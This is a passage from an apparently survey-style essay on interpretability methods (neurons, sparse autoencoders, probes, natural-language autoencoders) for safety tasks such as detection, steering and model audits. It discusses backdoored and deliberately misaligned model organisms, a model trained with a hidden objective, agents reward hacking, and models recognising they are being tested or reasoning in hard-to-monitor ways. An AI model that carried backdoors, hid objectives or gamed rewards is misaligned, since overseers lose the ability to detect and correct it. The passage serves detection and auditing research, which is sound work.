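These two studies don't show that neurons detect things better than SAEs do. Kantamneni and colleagues gave every method labels. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons from their descriptions, but someone could choose SAE features the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test is closer to a direct comparison. Single neurons beat single learned features on most of its 113 tasks, although Shabalin and Piotrowski used labels to choose the units.

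A detector that needs no labels is most useful when a kind of harm is new and examples are scarce, but it still needs a cutoff. If 100 of 100,000 texts are harmful, and a neuron flags 90 of them along with 1% of the rest, it produces 999 false alarms, or about 11 for every harmful text it catches. A stricter cutoff might reduce the false alarms to 100, but some labelled text is needed to find that cutoff and measure how many harmful texts it misses.

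### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of an SAE feature's contribution vector, or of a neuron's value vector, to the residual stream while the model generates text. Arora and colleagues changed a model's answer about state capitals by steering a few neurons, but a general steering tool has to work for any concept without making the text worse.

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to measure this. A judge model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), for following the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

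score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, so an intervention gets no credit for inserting the concept if it ruins the grammar.

SAEs did badly on this test. Several simple methods beat them, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains few parameters and is one of the benchmark's baselines, though this doesn't show that SAEs can match prompting. The dictionaries therefore did contain vectors that steer well, and much of the difficulty was in finding them. But supervision gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that researchers can train them without labels for any particular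 concept.

Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' value vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. This looks much better than the SAE results on AxBench, but some of the difference may come from how the neurons were selected. Their agent could see both what makes each neuron fire and what it writes, and steering depends on what it writes.

### Whether easily described features steer better

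Learned features most clearly outperform neurons on automated descriptions. That advantage would matter in practice if features with better descriptions also steered models better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this link by training 90 SAEs on the residual streams of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used SAEBench to measure how well a judge could predict when each SAE's features fire, and AxBench to measure how well 100 of its features steered the model.

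They then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the better descriptions also steered better. Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, about 65% of pairs agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, with no clear link at an L0 of 520 or more. In contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering with interpretable features may not require high sparsity.

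Wang and colleagues next chose features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features that caused the largest changes. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier method of the same kind. Among these features, the link between description and steering disappeared.

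The second finding may be weaker than it looks. According to the outline of the method, it compares an SAE's description score with how much the new selection improved its steering. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, which would weaken the link between score and improvement even if good descriptions did help. The first finding is more straightforward, and it fits Paulo and colleagues' 2024 observation that features with unclear triggers sometimes had clear effects. A description score is therefore a poor guide to what a unit does, presumably for neurons as much as for learned features.

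### Finding hidden behaviour in finetuned models

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, and so can't collect labelled examples of it. Researchers practise on "model organisms", models that they have deliberately given a flaw. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds:

- A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.
- In emergent misalignment, training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too.
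- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though those outputs don't mention the trait.

Researchers compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. Finetuning starts from the earlier model's weights, so each neuron usually remains recognisable. This let them find neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that discover the behaviour from the weights. This is especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who only tries prompts sees nothing wrong until one happens to contain the trigger. The same approach also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

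There is also evidence that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description written for the original model should stay useful after finetuning, at least for many neurons.

SAEs have also helped with audits. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. Researchers can also run the original and finetuned models on the same prompts, subtract the original's average activation vector from the finetuned model's, and look for SAE features that point in the direction of the difference. For example, if the average moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the difference is (0, 2), so a feature with the vector (0, 1) is the obvious candidate. This works only if the prompts bring out a difference between the two models, so it could miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in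 the prompts.

It's hard to say which approach is better for audits because these studies used different tasks. All of the tasks were also easier than auditing a commercial model, where post-training changes many behaviours at once and nobody has confirmed that there is a single hidden behaviour to find.

### What each approach costs

A model's neurons are available without further training, while a dictionary needs its own training run, often on billions of tokens. The dictionary can also be larger than the model it describes. Qwen3-8B has 36 feed-forward layers with 12,288 neurons each, and its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. An earlier study of Qwen3 models used transcoders with 163,840 features. Each feature needs a detecting direction and a contribution vector, so a transcoder of that size for every layer of Qwen3-8B would bring the total to about 48 billion parameters, compared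 with about 8 billion in the model itself.

| For Qwen3-8B | Neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Units to describe | 442,368 | 5.9 million |
| Extra parameters | None | 48 billion |

The transcoders would have about six times as many parameters as the language model. Storing them would take nearly 100 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Counting each neuron's two signs separately doubles the first figure in the table, but it is still far below the second.

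For reading a single prediction, transcoders are more practical than neurons. With 100 active features per layer, the transcoders would have 3,600 active units on a token. In the Qwen3 models that inneratom-ai measured, keeping the loss within 2.9% of its original value took between 31,000 and 187,000 neurons. These figures overstate the transcoders' advantage, since replacing every layer with one would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. Still, a dictionary is fairly easy to read once it has been built and described, whereas neurons take less work to prepare and more to read.

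The *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous online project, gives an idea of what a complete search involves. Its makers pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" This took 1.9 million replies, including retries. In about 4% of the final replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI (in one case, a smallpox virus). The pushes were very strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream, so these replies don't show what the neurons normally do. The search also covered only one question. Pushing 5.9 million learned features in one direction each would take nearly seven times as many trials.

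After finetuning a model, researchers can keep using its old SAE dictionary, but it may have no feature for whatever the finetuning added. If they train a new one, many of its features will differ for reasons unrelated to the finetuning, since even two SAEs trained on the same activity shared only 30% to 42% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Reading neurons directly has an advantage here because they keep their positions through finetuning. But a model trained from scratch has new neurons, and someone has to describe them all again.

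Once researchers have chosen a neuron, linear probe or SAE feature to use as a monitor, running it takes little compute. The model already computes its neurons' activations. A linear probe adds one dot product, and so does a single SAE feature if the SAE's design allows researchers to compute it separately from the others.

### Working without a complete decomposition

In these comparisons, probes and prompts were often the strongest methods for detection and steering, and neither involves dividing a model into units. Because of this, some researchers argue that safety work doesn't need a complete decomposition of either kind.

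The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, and found that linear probes did better. In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away that year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures its progress with experiments on them.

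The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so it looks for uses that don't require either. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators will want to know whether it was sabotaging the code or was confused. Gathering evidence about that one incident is much easier than proving that the model would never sabotage code. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda cites as an influence Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested.

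Goodfire, the company that made the most prominent recent case for neurons, also uses simpler tools for some purposes. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to get a high score, and that work fast enough for real-time use on a large scale. Kowal, Lewis and McGrath contributed to both this work and the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues.

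Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the research on dictionaries, announced a similar shift in December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, and a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If reading what a model writes catches fewer problems, developers need a way to read its internal activity now, even without a full account of its mechanisms.

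Researchers are finding it feasible to translate a language model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic used a tool that does this when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A complete account of that activity has been difficult to produce.

### Translating activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector from the residual stream into a few short paragraphs, and the second approximately reconstructs the vector from those paragraphs alone. Both parts are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The text takes the place of an SAE's sparse code.

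The finished versions had an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8, no better than many SAEs. But they rebuild the vector from words alone, so the error includes whatever the description failed to convey. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a transcoder's activations with descriptions in 2025, the layer performed about as well as one set to zero.

Low error doesn't make the text true, however. The training objective doesn't require the words to be readable or to mean what a person would take them to mean. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on another model's summaries of the passage so far, then penalize drift from that starting point. The initial training alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, so a good part of the final score may come from restating the passage. The explanations also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty,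 the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The tool has still been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. On the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective, AI agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

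This method takes a lot of compute, because its first part is a full copy of the model and its second is a copy of the model's earlier layers, and together they describe the residual stream at only one depth. The output also doesn't show how any particular feed-forward layer computed what it added to the stream.

### The reply from those who want a full account

A probe detects what it was trained to detect. If a model has a flaw that nobody has imagined, there are no examples to train on, and a monitor for cheating may not detect it. Text explanations are more open-ended, but they can be incomplete or contain fabrications, so researchers need another way to check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs partly with steering and training data, and partly with attribution graphs, which are circuits usually built from learned features, so the quicker tool still depended to some extent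 on the slower kind of research.

Cammarata replies instead that a full account may be closer than people think. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata's audits suggest, researchers can study them and their circuits directly instead of designing ever better reconstruction objectives, and AI agents can run very large numbers of experiments.

Anthropic's difficulties don't refute this, because its attempts at a full account relied mainly on learned dictionaries. But readable neurons are only the start of such an account. In the largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested, about 286,000 neurons matter on a single token. Agents could perhaps describe that many, but someone would also have to explain how they work together.
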